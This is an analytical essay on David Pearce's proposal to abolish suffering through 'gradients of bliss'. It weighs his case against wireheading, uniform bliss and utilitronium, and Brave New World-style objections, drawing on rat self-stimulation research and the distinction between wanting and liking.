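# David Pearce's gradients of bliss and the case against uniform wireheading

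## What does Pearce propose?

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that biotechnology can and should abolish suffering in every creature able to feel. He first made the case in an online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). The philosopher Nick Bostrom contacted him after reading it, and in early 1998 they founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote the use of technology to overcome human biological limits. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes Pearce's utopia as one in which motivation would come from "gradients of bliss" instead of pleasure and pain.

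Gradients of bliss are levels of well-being that rise and fall with circumstances but never drop below neutral. A person with such a mind would still have better and worse hours and act on the difference, but even the worst would be pleasant. In posts collected on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce compares this to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is enjoyable throughout. He thinks genetic reform could extend that pattern to all of waking and dreaming life, with low points better than the best moments people have now.

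As a negative utilitarian, Pearce holds that preventing suffering always takes priority over creating pleasure. In *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, Pearce (2019) argues that this ethic requires more than painless contentment. Disappointment is also a form of suffering, so a negative utilitarian cannot, other things being equal, want a future that anyone finds even slightly disappointing to contemplate. In *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On*, an interview with William Joy (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he accepts the label "lexical" for his view, with happiness serving as a tiebreaker between outcomes that contain equal suffering. A tiebreaker is a fairly weak basis for a civilisation of superhuman joy, but the proposal does not depend on it. In his essay collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) stresses that one need not be a utilitarian of any kind to support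 the plan.

### Set-point and treadmill

Hedonic tone is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and hedonic zero is the neutral point between the two. When the website Plausible Futures asked Pearce how to measure happiness, he granted that this is not an exact science and suggested starting by asking people where they stand on a scale from -10 through 0 to +10. The hedonic set-point is the average level of well-being to which a person tends to return. Emtman (2020) explains in *Superhappiness*, a radio programme about Pearce, that it can lie anywhere on the scale. An ordinary day may therefore be mildly pleasant for one person and mildly grim for another.

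The hedonic treadmill is the set of feedback processes that pull mood back towards the set-point after good or bad events. The 1995 manifesto gives the examples of lottery winners, newly-weds and footballers who score a hat-trick in a cup final, whose elation fades. Pearce concludes that wealth and political reform, however worthwhile, cannot lift average well-being past a genetic ceiling. He cites twin studies, which point to a partly heritable set-point, and research suggesting that people left quadriplegic by an accident are typically neither more nor less unhappy six months later than they were before it.

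This conflates the hedonic treadmill with the inherited set-point, two ideas with separate histories, as the pseudonymous essayist reductholism argues in *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project*. Brickman and Campbell introduced the treadmill in 1971 as a process of adaptation and made no claim about genes. Lykken and Tellegen proposed the inherited set-point in 1996. In their twin data, genetic variation accounted for 44 to 52 per cent of the differences in well-being, and for close to 80 per cent of the differences that were stable over time. Later research qualified both ideas. Diener, Lucas and Scollon argued in 2006 that set-points can change and that people differ considerably in how far they adapt. Headey found in long-term German survey data that life goals and choices of activity have lasting effects on well-being.

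So Pearce's dismissal of social reform is too strong. His positive proposal is less exposed, because it needs genes to have a large influence on the set-point and does not need them to have the only one. (A heritable baseline is, of course, no guarantee that anybody can find the genes that would move it safely.)

Pearce proposes what he calls recalibration, which means raising the set-point while keeping the rises and falls around it. In 1995 he wrote of escaping the treadmill's feedback mechanisms by sabotaging them. By 2007 he wanted to keep the treadmill but with a far higher set-point, and in HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025) he compares the set-point to an adjustable thermostat and says that abolishing the treadmill is not the goal. The later version is better because if mood never settled after good news, the next piece of news would have less effect on it.

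### Three ways to steer by feeling

In "The Abolitionist Project", the 2007 essay that opens his collection, Pearce describes three ways feelings could guide an intelligent agent. The first is gradients of ill-being, where everything feels bad and the agent moves towards whatever feels less bad. The second is the mixture of pleasures and pains that most people know. The third is gradients of well-being alone. He excludes wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres regardless of what happens outside, because he thinks it destroys sensitivity to the environment.

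The mixture needs no defence, since nearly everyone lives by it. In *Life in the Far North*, a 2006 essay for his network of websites, BLTC Research, Pearce supports the other two with examples of people alive today. At one extreme are people with chronic pain or lifelong depression, some of whom cannot even imagine being happy. All their days are bad, but some are worse than others, and a motivational system "of sorts" still functions. They spend their lives trying to minimise ill-being. At the other extreme are hyperthymic people, whose mood and energy are lastingly high without mania. They too have better and worse days, and their favourite activities make them happier still. Pearce describes them as energetic, productive and creative, and says they respond appropriately to what happens around them.

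Pearce infers that a mind can guide its choices without crossing hedonic zero. If a person can choose between two bad options by feeling which is less bad, another person should be able to choose between two good ones by feeling which is better.

The depressives show that some guidance survives without pleasure, but not that it works well. Pearce himself writes of the learned helplessness and "behavioural despair" that blight their lives. He blames this on low mood and expects the opposite at the top of the scale, where greater well-being typically strengthens motivation. The hyperthymics are better evidence, but they show only that a high average mood can coexist with useful variation, which is a little weaker than what he needs. Most of them presumably still find a burn painful and a bereavement dreadful, so their lives don't test whether existence wholly above zero would work.

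The closest existing equivalent to such a trial is the case of Jo Cameron, whose rare mutations leave her almost without pain or anxiety. In the Pearce and Joy interview, Pearce names her as someone to study and says researchers should look in particular for the non-obvious pitfalls of being innately happy. He nonetheless advocates, and tentatively predicts, a hyperthymic civilisation.

### The compass stuck on north

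Pearce's 2006 essay replies to Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist who studies how badly people predict what will make them happy. In an interview about his book *Stumbling on Happiness*, Gilbert advises anyone offered a pill for permanent happiness to run away from it. He compares emotion to a compass that we use to decide how to act, and he considers a compass "perpetually stuck on NORTH" worthless.

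Pearce points to people whose mood seldom leaves one end of the scale. Millions seem stuck in low mood, and a lucky few seem always to be happy, but in both groups feelings still vary and can guide behaviour. In the BLTC essay, Pearce argues that this guidance depends on how sensitively our feelings respond to differences in what we meet, "not our absolute position on the pleasure-pain axis". He borrows a well-known definition of information as "a difference that makes a difference". By this definition, a feeling that never changes carries no information, however good or bad it is. Feelings that range from very good to superb can carry as much information as feelings that range from awful to tolerable.

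He also compares happiness with humour. In 1998 researchers at the University of California found that electrically stimulating a small region in the left supplementary motor area of the brain makes a person laugh and find everything funny. Someone in that state could not tell a sublime joke from a terrible pun. A society that wanted both constant amusement and good taste could instead make everything funnier while keeping some things funnier than others. Even its gravest concerns would then be funnier than our best comedy. Pearce calls the example grotesque, but it shows that raising the overall level of a response need not make it less discriminating.

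This answers the objection in Gilbert's compass image. Gilbert's pill would hold the needle in one place, but Pearce is not proposing that pill, and he concedes that "permanently happy" is a misleading description of what he wants. Gilbert also thinks that fear and anxiety are necessary, because people who imagine how terribly things could go wrong take steps to prevent it. He says the word for animals that cannot feel distress, fear or pain is "extinct". Differences in pleasure alone do not answer this objection. Pearce has to show that a drop from one pleasure to a smaller one could move people as reliably as dread does, which depends as much on how brains work as on the information the drop carries.

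### Hume's hungry animals

The idea is much older than genetics. Pearce opens the same essay with a passage from Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in which the sceptic Philo lists four circumstances that produce most of the misery in the world. The first is the use of pain, as well as pleasure, to stir animals to action. Philo says that pleasure in its various degrees would seem to be enough. Animals might live in constant enjoyment, and when they were hungry, thirsty or weary they might feel "a diminution of pleasure" instead of pain, which would prompt them to look for what they needed.

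Philo supports this with two observations. People pursue pleasure as eagerly as they avoid pain, or at least could have been made to. Animals are also free from pain for an hour at a time, which suggests that they can live without it. Pain required as specific a design of their organs as sight or hearing did.

Hume's Philo argues that nobody who looks at a world with so much apparently needless pain could infer that a benevolent God made it. He only has to show that painless motivation is conceivable and that pain does not look necessary, and he concedes that it may be necessary after all. Pearce has to show more, because he wants somebody to build a system of painless motivation. Philo's examples are also limited to hunger, thirst and weariness, which come on slowly enough for a gentle prompt to work, whereas someone touching a hot stove has to react at once.

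### The arithmetic

To illustrate the proposal with invented numbers, suppose that on today's scale a burn feels like -8, resting like 0 and a meal like +3.

| | Today | Add 70 to each | Stretch to a range of +70 to +100 | Hold all at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | -8 | 62 | 73 | 80 |
| Rest | 0 | 70 | 85 | 80 |
| Meal | +3 | 73 | 89.5 | 80 |

After 70 is added to every score, the burn is still 8 points worse than resting and the meal still 3 points better, because (*a* + 70) − (*b* + 70) = *a* − *b* for any two experiences *a* and *b*. A creature that always moves from lower feeling to higher would therefore behave as before, pulling back its hand and looking for food. Utility in decision theory likewise has no natural zero, so adding a constant to every outcome changes no choice, even between gambles. The last column shows uniform bliss, in which the burn feels as good as the meal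 and nothing in the creature's feelings gives it a reason to move. According to HedWeb, Pearce said in 2025 that unvarying happiness, whether moderate or extreme, is the enemy of learning.

The remaining column uses the figures that Pearce likes to use. He imagines descendants whose feelings range, schematically, from +70 to +100, while ours range from -10 to +10. Their range spans 30 points and ours spans 20, so every gap between feelings grows by half. He offers this wider range as a response to people who worry that a life without lows would lack depth. On his scale, their equivalent of a dark night of the soul would still be better than our peak experiences.

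The idea of adding a constant also underlies Pearce's reassuring claim that a higher set-point need not change anyone's values, relationships or preferences. He compares it to waking up tomorrow in an extremely good mood. But he then tells Joy that this is the "homely story" he keeps for conservative audiences, and that he really expects life to change beyond imagining.

This assumes that a creature responds only to differences between hedonic values. If falling below zero has its own effect, such as seizing attention in a way that a lesser pleasure cannot, then adding 70 to every value removes that effect even though the differences stay the same.

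### Drugs first, then genes

Pearce would start with drugs. The 1995 manifesto describes how doctors at an American sanatorium gave iproniazid to veterans with tuberculosis in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy, though most had not been depressed beforehand, and by Pearce's account they did not develop tolerance to this effect. Recreational drugs, by contrast, trigger feedback that cancels their benefits. Pearce therefore hoped for long-acting mood-brighteners as a "stop-gap" until gene therapy arrived. He does not want medication to be the permanent solution, and asks whether even the keenest abolitionist would give every child a cocktail of drugs from birth. He would prefer parents to choose genomes that predispose their children to hyperthymia, perhaps with extra copies of the gene variants responsible.

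In 2025 Pearce told Joy that progress in psychiatric medication over recent decades had been disappointing, and that almost half of depressed patients who take it remain resistant to treatment. He thought routine gene therapy for mood was decades away at best, and he expected suffering to last at least several more centuries.

Pearce's 2026 posts, collected on HedWeb, are a little more hopeful about the science. He thinks changes to a dozen or so genes could remove most of the intensity of unpleasant experience. These genes include SCN9A, which affects pain signalling, and FAAH, which affects the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. He admits that the difficulties are huge, since many genes influence mood and each has other effects. He believes AI could help design the right combinations, and wonders whether the work might take decades rather than the centuries he once expected. He fears the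 project is utopian because of the politics.

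## Why does he reject wireheading and uniform bliss?

Pearce lists wireheading, along with drugs and genes, as a technical means of abolishing suffering. He grants that it banishes physical and psychological pain, harms nobody else, uses few resources and is arguably less offensive to human dignity than having sex. Its bad reputation comes largely from experiments on laboratory rats.

### The rats and the lever

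In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds was exploring the rat midbrain at McGill University when one of his electrodes missed its target. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces part of his 1956 article about what followed. The experimenters gave the rat's brain a mild shock whenever it went to one corner of a box, and it kept going back. They could steer it almost anywhere by giving a shock for every step in the right direction. Then they withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and brain stimulation halfway along the right arm. The rat always stopped halfway and never went on to the food.

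*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the later method, in which the rat stimulated itself by pressing a pedal that closed a circuit through a pair of silver wires in its brain. Each pulse lasted at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get another. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With current at a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and often about 5,000 if the electrode was in the rear of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. The highest rates, at a site in the midbrain, reached 7,000 presses an hour.

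One rat pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats also crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal. They endured far more painful shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure for food.

In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, Pearce describes rats that press a lever up to 10,000 times an hour, go a whole day and night without rest, and cross a powerfully electrified grid. Olds's results support the claims about the sleepless day and the grid. However, 10,000 presses an hour is well above Olds's figure of 7,000, and Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook illustration, gives only 5,000. Pearce also writes that the rat eventually dies of self-neglect, whereas the rat in Olds's 48-hour test fell asleep.

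A more serious problem is HedWeb's claim that stimulating the pleasure centres "never palls". Olds found that this depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus went on for as long as they physically could, but rats with electrodes further forward slowed down. One of these pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Olds thought this looked like genuine satiation.

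### Wanting and liking

Even the rats that pressed the lever tirelessly may not have enjoyed it. In the 1956 article, Olds wrote that the lever gave a numerical measure of the strength of an animal's "desire", and that is still the safest description of what it measured.

Researchers have since learned to measure desire and enjoyment separately. As *On the physiology of jouissance* explains, they use a rat's facial reactions to judge how much it likes a taste, and the effort it will make for a reward to judge how much it wants that reward. Interfering with dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with pleasure, does not change a rat's reactions to sugar. Raising dopamine is not enough to make people feel pleasure.

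The neuroscientists Berridge and Robinson, quoted in *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, attribute wanting to large, robust brain systems that include dopamine, and liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes the liking system as a network of small "hedonic hotspots" and suggests that its fragility may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

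Animals will also press levers for dopamine activity alone. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, eight mice had two levers, one of which delivered light pulses that excited their dopamine neurons. They pressed that lever more and more over the first few sessions and largely ignored the other. Lever-pressing is therefore poor evidence of bliss, though the mice may have felt something pleasant.

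Olds's electrodes therefore probably produced mainly desire, with an unknown amount of pleasure. His current excited cells out to at least half a millimetre from the tip of the wire, so it could not target a hotspot precisely. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, activating these areas in rodents can raise or lower either liking or wanting, depending on the exact site.

Pearce knows about the distinction between desire and pleasure. HedWeb's essay on wireheading mentions it as something "some investigators believe", but then says that pleasure itself shows no tolerance. In an essay on population ethics in his collection, Pearce corrects this and says that desire, not pleasure, shows no tolerance. The correction weakens his argument more than he admits, because the same essay treats wireheading as an "existence-proof" that unlimited lifelong well-being is feasible. An animal that never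 stops wanting something doesn't prove this, and might even be miserable. Whether stimulated pleasure would fade remains an open question. The answer has little effect on the case for gradients of bliss, since the best evidence for them comes from hyperthymic people.

Pearce's arguments against uniform bliss must also apply to a device without the defects of 1950s electrodes. Someone might one day build one that acts on liking alone and keeps it at its maximum for life.

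### Arguments against a better wire

Pearce's main argument is that uniform reward destroys sensitivity to the environment. This is true almost by definition of a device that runs constantly, because the reward stays the same whatever happens. But in his 2013 essay *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, he extends the argument to self-stimulation, which he thinks is inconsistent with intelligence or critical insight because it is "uniformly rewarding".

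The rat experiments don't support this. An electrical reward can carry information if it depends on what the animal does. When Olds had rats run a maze for brain stimulation, their time on the first run of the day fell from more than 100 seconds to 12 over four days. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), rats made better decisions when they worked for stimulation than when they worked for food. The hungry rat on the T-shaped platform had a different problem, which was that food could not compete with such a strong reward.

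The split between wanting and liking raises a harder difficulty. If different brain systems produce them, a mind might in principle like everything equally and still want some things more than others. Its desires would guide it while its pleasure stayed constant. Pearce's argument does not rule this out. (Such a mind might not keep wanting the right things for long, since animals normally learn what to want partly from what they have liked.)

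Pearce also argues that wireheading is not evolutionarily stable, because wireheads would not want to raise baby wireheads and selection would work against them. Brian Tomasik (2014), who writes about reducing suffering, agrees that faking one's own reward signals is maladaptive. If a drug is common enough in the environment, he expects evolution to favour animals that don't find it very rewarding.

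This is a prediction about which creatures will survive, not about which are better off. It also requires some people to stay off the wire, because if everyone wireheaded, there would be nobody to outbreed them. Pearce objects that universal wireheading would effectively end the human experiment. He also expects future people to stop ageing and to have children rarely, perhaps under collective control. In that world, a contented wirehead who never dies is not obviously at a disadvantage.

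Tomasik offers a better reason to expect people to refuse. He imagines a parent who gives full weight to their own happiness and half weight to that of each of two children. Plugging in would make the parent happy but leave nobody to look after the children, so it would be a loss by the parent's present values. But with these weights, it is a loss only if the parent gains less than half of what the children lose between them, and a device that delivered superhuman bliss could easily give the parent more than that. People would reliably refuse only if they had values that they would not trade for pleasure at any fixed rate.

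Another attraction of recalibration is that it can leave such values alone. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven can keep that preference at a higher hedonic tone, whereas under uniform bliss both would be equally delightful. Pearce argues in *david pearce on hedonic moral realism*, a page on the forum LessWrong, that we could enrich life this way without taking a stance on what future people ought to value.

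That makes recalibration easier to accept for people who disagree about ethics, but Pearce is not very attached to existing values. He would prefer a radical change in what people enjoy, and cites Genghis Khan's delight in seeing his enemies' cities reduced to ashes. In the 2013 essay he also doubts whether the self would survive recalibration, and whether its survival matters ethically. He points out that people rarely complain that an orgasm lasted too long because they lost their sense of identity. If that brief loss is no objection to the pleasure, he needs another reason to object to a permanent loss of self.

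One of his reasons is the suffering of others, and this argument should carry the most weight for a negative utilitarian. He says that only humans or their successors could phase out the cruelties of the rest of the living world, and that they may eventually have responsibilities far beyond Earth. If they all wireheaded, they would do nothing about either and would abandon any creatures within reach that were still suffering.

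Under this argument, most people could still wirehead and leave the work to a few who stayed alert. The argument also stops applying once the work is done. But Pearce thinks nobody yet knows how far the responsibilities of a superintelligent civilisation would extend, so somebody might have to stay alert for a very long time.

### What he concedes

Pearce objects to wireheading as a plan for everyone, but seems content to let individuals choose it. HedWeb criticizes the "ill-defined" ethical constraints that prevent its use and refinement for people whose depression resists treatment. It also says that human subjects do not stimulate themselves to death, and that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. The page opens with the Dalai Lama's remark to a 2005 neuroscience congress that he would be the first patient if a riskless electrode could free him from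 negative emotions without impairing his intelligence and critical mind.

In the 2007 essay, Pearce admits that his dismissal of wireheading "may be too quick". In the far future, people might hand over everything unpleasant or mundane to computers, prostheses and robots while enjoying uniform bliss, or some other state that nobody could improve on. In his 2006 reply to Gilbert, he similarly concedes that a compass is redundant once the traveller has arrived. He calls these possibilities speculative. They depend on machines being able to avoid damage without feeling pain, which he considers relatively uncontroversial for existing computers.

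This weakens the argument about sensitivity. A civilisation has to detect fires and faults, but the minds that enjoy themselves need not do the detecting. Pearce's remaining argument is one of prudence. Until people better understand where such changes would lead, he advises them to pursue great intelligence as well as great happiness. He adds that maximising happiness is not urgent in the way that abolishing suffering is.

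The advice is sound, because wrongly choosing uniform bliss would be harder to correct than wrongly choosing gradients of bliss. People living on gradients could still decide to switch, while people in uniform bliss would have no motive to switch back, or to check whether the machines that kept them alive were still working.

### If pleasure is the good

Prudence only postpones the question of what to aim for in the end. The 2013 essay raises an extreme version of that question, which is whether to convert everything into utilitronium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Classical utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. A mind that runs on gradients of bliss spends time below its peak and uses some of its matter for memory, perception and thought. On Pearce's illustrative scale, a mind that averages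 +85 has 15 points less, on average, than one held at +100. A strict classical utilitarian therefore seems bound to want that mind converted into utilitronium, along with everything else.

Pearce imagines self-replicating probes spreading the conversion through the galaxy and beyond at close to the speed of light, in a "utilitronium shockwave". The technology may be centuries or millennia away, but utilitarians still have a duty to work towards it, since they cannot value a pleasure less merely because it comes later.

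Pearce gives two reasons to favour gradients of bliss. For the foreseeable future, even strict classical utilitarians must work for minds that respond to information, and utilitronium appeals to almost no one except a few "hyper-systematisers" who like its simplicity. Neither reason is much of an objection to uniform bliss in principle. If utilitarians need clever minds only for the time being, gradients are just a stage on the way to utilitronium. An outcome isn't shown to be bad because few people are enthusiastic about it, and Pearce himself asks whether it is really so outrageous to treat the history of life as a stepping stone to "cosmic nirvana". Anyone who is sure that it is outrageous has a reason to doubt that pleasure is the only good.

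Pearce avoids the conclusion because he is a negative utilitarian. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means. Pearce replies that classical utilitarians are the ones who would have to erase human civilisation, to make utilitronium. Negative utilitarians have no further duty once suffering is gone, so they can leave a happy civilisation as it is. He also imagines a genie who offers him rapidly growing bliss in exchange for someone else's agony, which would also grow, but more slowly. He would decline, but a classical utilitarian would have to accept.

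Pearce weakened this exemption in his 2025 interview with William Joy, where he let happiness break ties between outcomes that contain equal suffering. A painless civilisation and a universe of utilitronium both contain none, so the tiebreaker favours utilitronium. He could reply that the prospect of conversion would distress the people facing it, so the suffering would not be equal. But a painless conversion would cause no such distress if it came without warning.

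Pearce could instead drop the tiebreaker, or say that it creates no duty. But without the tiebreaker, a world full of bliss is no better than an empty one. He already accepts that negative utilitarianism would logically require ending a world of continuing misery if this could be done painlessly, but he argues that it could not, since even planning it would cause distress.

For those who remain divided, Pearce suggests a compromise he calls theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective. The shockwave would begin outside the inhabited region and spare an island, or an archipelago, of minds living on gradients of bliss. He thinks most of the islanders would not mind, just as most people today would not care if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium.

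Classical utilitarians would get nearly everything they want. If the islands held a millionth of the available matter, sparing them would reduce the possible pleasure by at most a millionth. But a strict maximiser has no reason to give up even that, except that the islanders might resist, so the bargain would last only as long as they could defend themselves.

The comparison with the moon is also doubtful. Lunar rock is of little use to anyone, but the islanders' descendants might want to live in other galaxies, and other creatures may live there already. If those creatures are suffering, a negative utilitarian would want somebody to help them. A shockwave moving at close to the speed of light would probably reach the creatures before any rescuers and turn them into utilitronium as well.

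## Would permanently happy minds stop striving and thinking, as in Brave New World?

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world state grows people in bottles, sorts them into five castes and trains them from infancy to like their place. It also supplies soma, a pleasure drug that removes any remaining bad feelings. This society appalls most readers, even though most of its citizens are content. Critics of engineered happiness cite the book because they fear that people who always feel good would stop wanting anything better and stop thinking.

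Pearce replied in his 2000 essay "Brave New World?". He admires the novel as satire but thinks it has done harm by delaying research into better moods and scaring people away from existing treatments.

### A poor sort of pleasure drug

Pearce compares soma to an opiate, or to a tranquilliser without the hangover. Soma gives nobody new ideas or deeper sympathy for others. When Lenina Crowne tires of an official's lecture, she swallows half a gramme and sits thinking of nothing. Bernard Marx takes four tablets to get through a flight. Linda, mother of the outsider known as the Savage, takes up to twenty grammes a day and dies of an overdose.

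Soma doesn't make people in Brave New World reliably happy. They take it because they feel gloomy or angry, and Lenina feels ill when she runs out. Bernard is melancholic, and the propaganda writer Helmholtz Watson suspects that he is wasting his talent. The state gives small children electric shocks to put them off books. Pearce says Huxley has flattened both the highs and the lows of his citizens' feelings, whereas Pearce wants to remove the lows and raise the highs.

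So the novel does not depict Pearce's proposal, but that does little to settle the political worry. A drug that gave people deep and interesting happiness might keep them quiet at least as well as one that gave shallow happiness, and they would have less to complain about.

Pearce has a better argument, which is that Huxley's society never changes because its rulers, the Controllers, prevent it. They ban history and subversive literature, have frozen scientific progress, and exile independent thinkers to islands. They also hold back automation because they think the lower castes would be restless without work. If contentment alone stopped people thinking, the Controllers would not need to do any of this. One of them, Mustapha Mond, defends the caste system by describing an experiment in which 22,000 Alphas, the cleverest caste, had an island to themselves and 19,000 died in a civil war. Pearce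 points out that Huxley never explains why an Alpha on soma could not be happy doing menial work.

The philosopher Mark Walker argues in *What is Living and What is Dead in Brave New World* (2013) that anyone who uses the novel against happiness pills should first set aside the parts of Huxley's society that a pill doesn't require: the artificial wombs, the alcohol that stunts some embryos and the indoctrination during sleep. But that society depends on them, and without them it is unclear what the objector wants us to imagine.

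Huxley later imagined a drug that enlightens people instead of pacifying them. In *Island* (1962), the people of Pala take "moksha-medicine" a few times a year to understand themselves and one another better, and their schools and customs help them use what they learn. *Island* isn't a model of Pearce's future, however, because the Palanese accept suffering as part of life and teach their children to cope with it. Pearce also thinks that mescaline and LSD, on which Huxley based his later utopia, are too unpredictable to make people reliably happy.

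### Would happy people be easier to rule?

Pearce argues that raised mood would make people harder to control. Rats and monkeys on SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac, climb the pecking order or stop taking part in it. They no longer let themselves be pushed around, though they don't seem to dominate the others. In his 1995 manifesto, Pearce adds that mania is most common in the upper social classes and depression among the poor, and he describes depression as partly an evolved way of submitting to prolonged stress and avoiding fights within the group.

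He concedes that the argument is not decisive. Properly controlled studies of altered serotonin function in humans were lacking when he wrote, and in the manifesto he calls his own accounts of single brain chemicals "travesties of the truth". The class differences are also weak evidence, because poverty may cause depression. A pecking order has a limited number of high places, so the rise of one treated animal shows little about what would happen if every animal were treated.

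Pearce's use of Prozac is also inconsistent. Early in the essay he likens soma to "a psychic anaesthetising SSRI like Prozac". If SSRIs make animals less submissive, a drug like that should have made Huxley's citizens unruly. As evidence that mood-raising drugs need not dull the mind, he also mentions that both sides in the Second World War gave combat troops amphetamines. He is right about that, but the soldiers were still under orders, and people can be alert, energetic and obedient at once.

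In *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce's essay, Charles McCormick argues that unhappy people often lead social change because they are the ones who feel the injustice. He thinks empathy requires some experience of other people's difficulties. This is only partly convincing, because severely depressed people seldom have the energy to lead a revolt, and someone can be moved by another person's mistreatment without being miserable. But McCormick also quotes Pearce's prediction that virtual reality combined with drugs is "likely to eclipse anything else on offer", and asks why anyone living in such a paradise would bother to repair the duller world outside.

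This objection is stronger because it applies even if Pearce's future people are clever, kind and energetic. They might spend all their energy on private pleasures. Pearce sees part of the danger and asks who would control the machinery that runs the virtual worlds, and whether it could ever be safe for everyone to be totally nice and totally happy. He reasonably says these topics deserve a book, but he leaves the questions open.

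McCormick is also sceptical about access. He argues that medical advances reach everyone only when withholding them would be costly or dangerous, or when they have become cheap, and by then the rich usually have something better. In his 2014 essay "High-Tech Jainism", Pearce answers that genetic technology is a form of information. He says the price of reading a genome is collapsing, and a pirated editing tool would be no worse than a pirated copy of Microsoft Word. The comparison works for data and software, but less well for clinics, embryo transfers and years of medical follow-up, which nobody can copy for free. Cheap access also doesn't settle who decides which genes count as improvements. McCormick expects parents to choose children who fit the prevailing standard of beauty, and fears that institutions might interfere in the name of the common good.

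Leon Kass, a physician who later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, argues in *Aldous Huxley Brave New World* (2000) that the problem would remain even if no institution interfered, because dehumanisation does not require a despot. People want health, comfort, pleasure and peace of mind. He expects them to buy these through free markets and modern medicine, choosing freely each time, until they end up in Huxley's world of trivial pursuits and "souls without loves or longings".

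Pearce relies on the same mechanism, so he cannot reply that his plan has no Controllers. In the 2014 essay he asks what hedonic set-point people would choose for a future child, on a scale from -10 to +10. His informal straw polls suggest an average of +7 or +8, with a perhaps surprising number choosing +10. He expects the level to ratchet upwards as those happy children later choose for their own children.

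Pearce's best answer is his passing remark that many parents are intensely ambitious for their offspring. Such parents would be unlikely to choose a placid child. Kass offers little evidence that free choice leads to apathy and tells doubters to look around them. Whether Kass is right depends largely on whether people can choose contentment and ambition together.

### Happiness and drive

In BLTC's essay, Pearce argues that permanently happy minds can keep striving and thinking. He expects greater well-being to strengthen motivation, and he argues that boosting dopamine in the brain's reward pathways also widens the range of things a creature finds rewarding. He therefore expects a happy society to be more varied than ours and less likely to stagnate.

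But dopamine mainly drives wanting, which can vary independently of liking, so evidence that dopamine makes animals more active is not evidence that happiness does. Pearce partly concedes this when he describes, "very crudely", what different drugs do. He says that drugs acting on dopamine strengthen the will, those acting on certain opioid receptors increase happiness, and some acting on serotonin deepen empathy. He hopes for safe drugs that combine these effects.

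The opioid and dopamine parts of such a design are separate, so designers could leave one out. Using only the opioid part might produce something much like soma, while using only the dopamine part might leave people striving restlessly and enjoying very little. A permanently happy mind could therefore keep striving, but happiness alone would not make it do so. Designers would have to build in the drive deliberately, and whoever controlled the design could decide how much to include.

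Hyperthymic people can't show that raising someone's mood would also raise their energy, because energy is part of the definition of hyperthymia. Some contented people do very little, and nobody calls them hyperthymic. Pearce accepts in his manifesto that some future people may be "laid-back lotus-eaters", though he predicts that dynamic high achievers will shape society.

He also vouches too quickly for hyperthymic people's other qualities. In the 2014 essay, Pearce writes that he knows of no evidence that empathy, intellectual prowess or good character is less common in them than in depressives. A lack of evidence is a weak basis for redesigning a species, and parents choosing a set-point would want to know how hyperthymic people compare with everyone else, rather than with depressives. Even a favourable comparison would leave some doubt, because hyperthymic people's occasional bad moods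 may help keep their judgement sound.

### Art, science and self-criticism

Objection 15 in the manifesto is that without suffering there would be no more Newtons, Picassos or Beethovens, and that people in perpetual euphoria would lose the capacity for fierce criticism, including of themselves. Pearce replies that intense bouts of creative energy are often indistinguishable from hypomania, a milder form of mania. He also thinks fear of criticism holds scholars back. Academics today tend to take attacks on their ideas personally, whereas happier ones might ask for criticism and welcome it ecstatically.

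This is plausible up to a point. People who find criticism less painful may look for more of it, but they also have to act on it. Under Pearce's gradients of bliss, a scientist who learned that her theory was wrong would feel less delighted than before, and the drop might be enough to make her change it.

Pearce uses a comparison with humour to argue that differences like this can survive at a higher general level. But self-criticism takes more than a ranking. A novelist who ranks her third draft above her second must still decide whether the third is good enough to publish. She could set that standard anywhere on the scale, even at +90, but falling short of it would have to bother her enough to make her write a fourth.

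His remarks on art raise a further difficulty. Pearce expects that once researchers know what aesthetic appreciation consists of in the brain, they will be able to amplify it. Our enjoyment of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* would then seem a "distracting tickle" by comparison, and transcendent beauty would no longer depend on "the vagaries of artistic genius". Audiences might benefit, but people would have one less reason to become artists, because someone who can make any canvas seem more beautiful has less need of a painter with twenty years of practice. Pearce would have to keep the gap between good and bad paintings wide enough for skill to matter.

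In the 2000 essay, Pearce asks whether blissful artists might be fooling themselves about the quality of their work. He suggests that we can't tell, because our own unhappy minds distort our taste, and that art about shades of delight would seem vapid to us. McCormick asks how Pearce transcended his own darkened mind. This is a good question, because if unhappy people can't judge the art of a happy civilisation, they can't predict that it will be great either. Science allows a fairer test, since an experiment or a proof can expose a mistake whatever mood the scientist is in.

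### Are sad people wiser?

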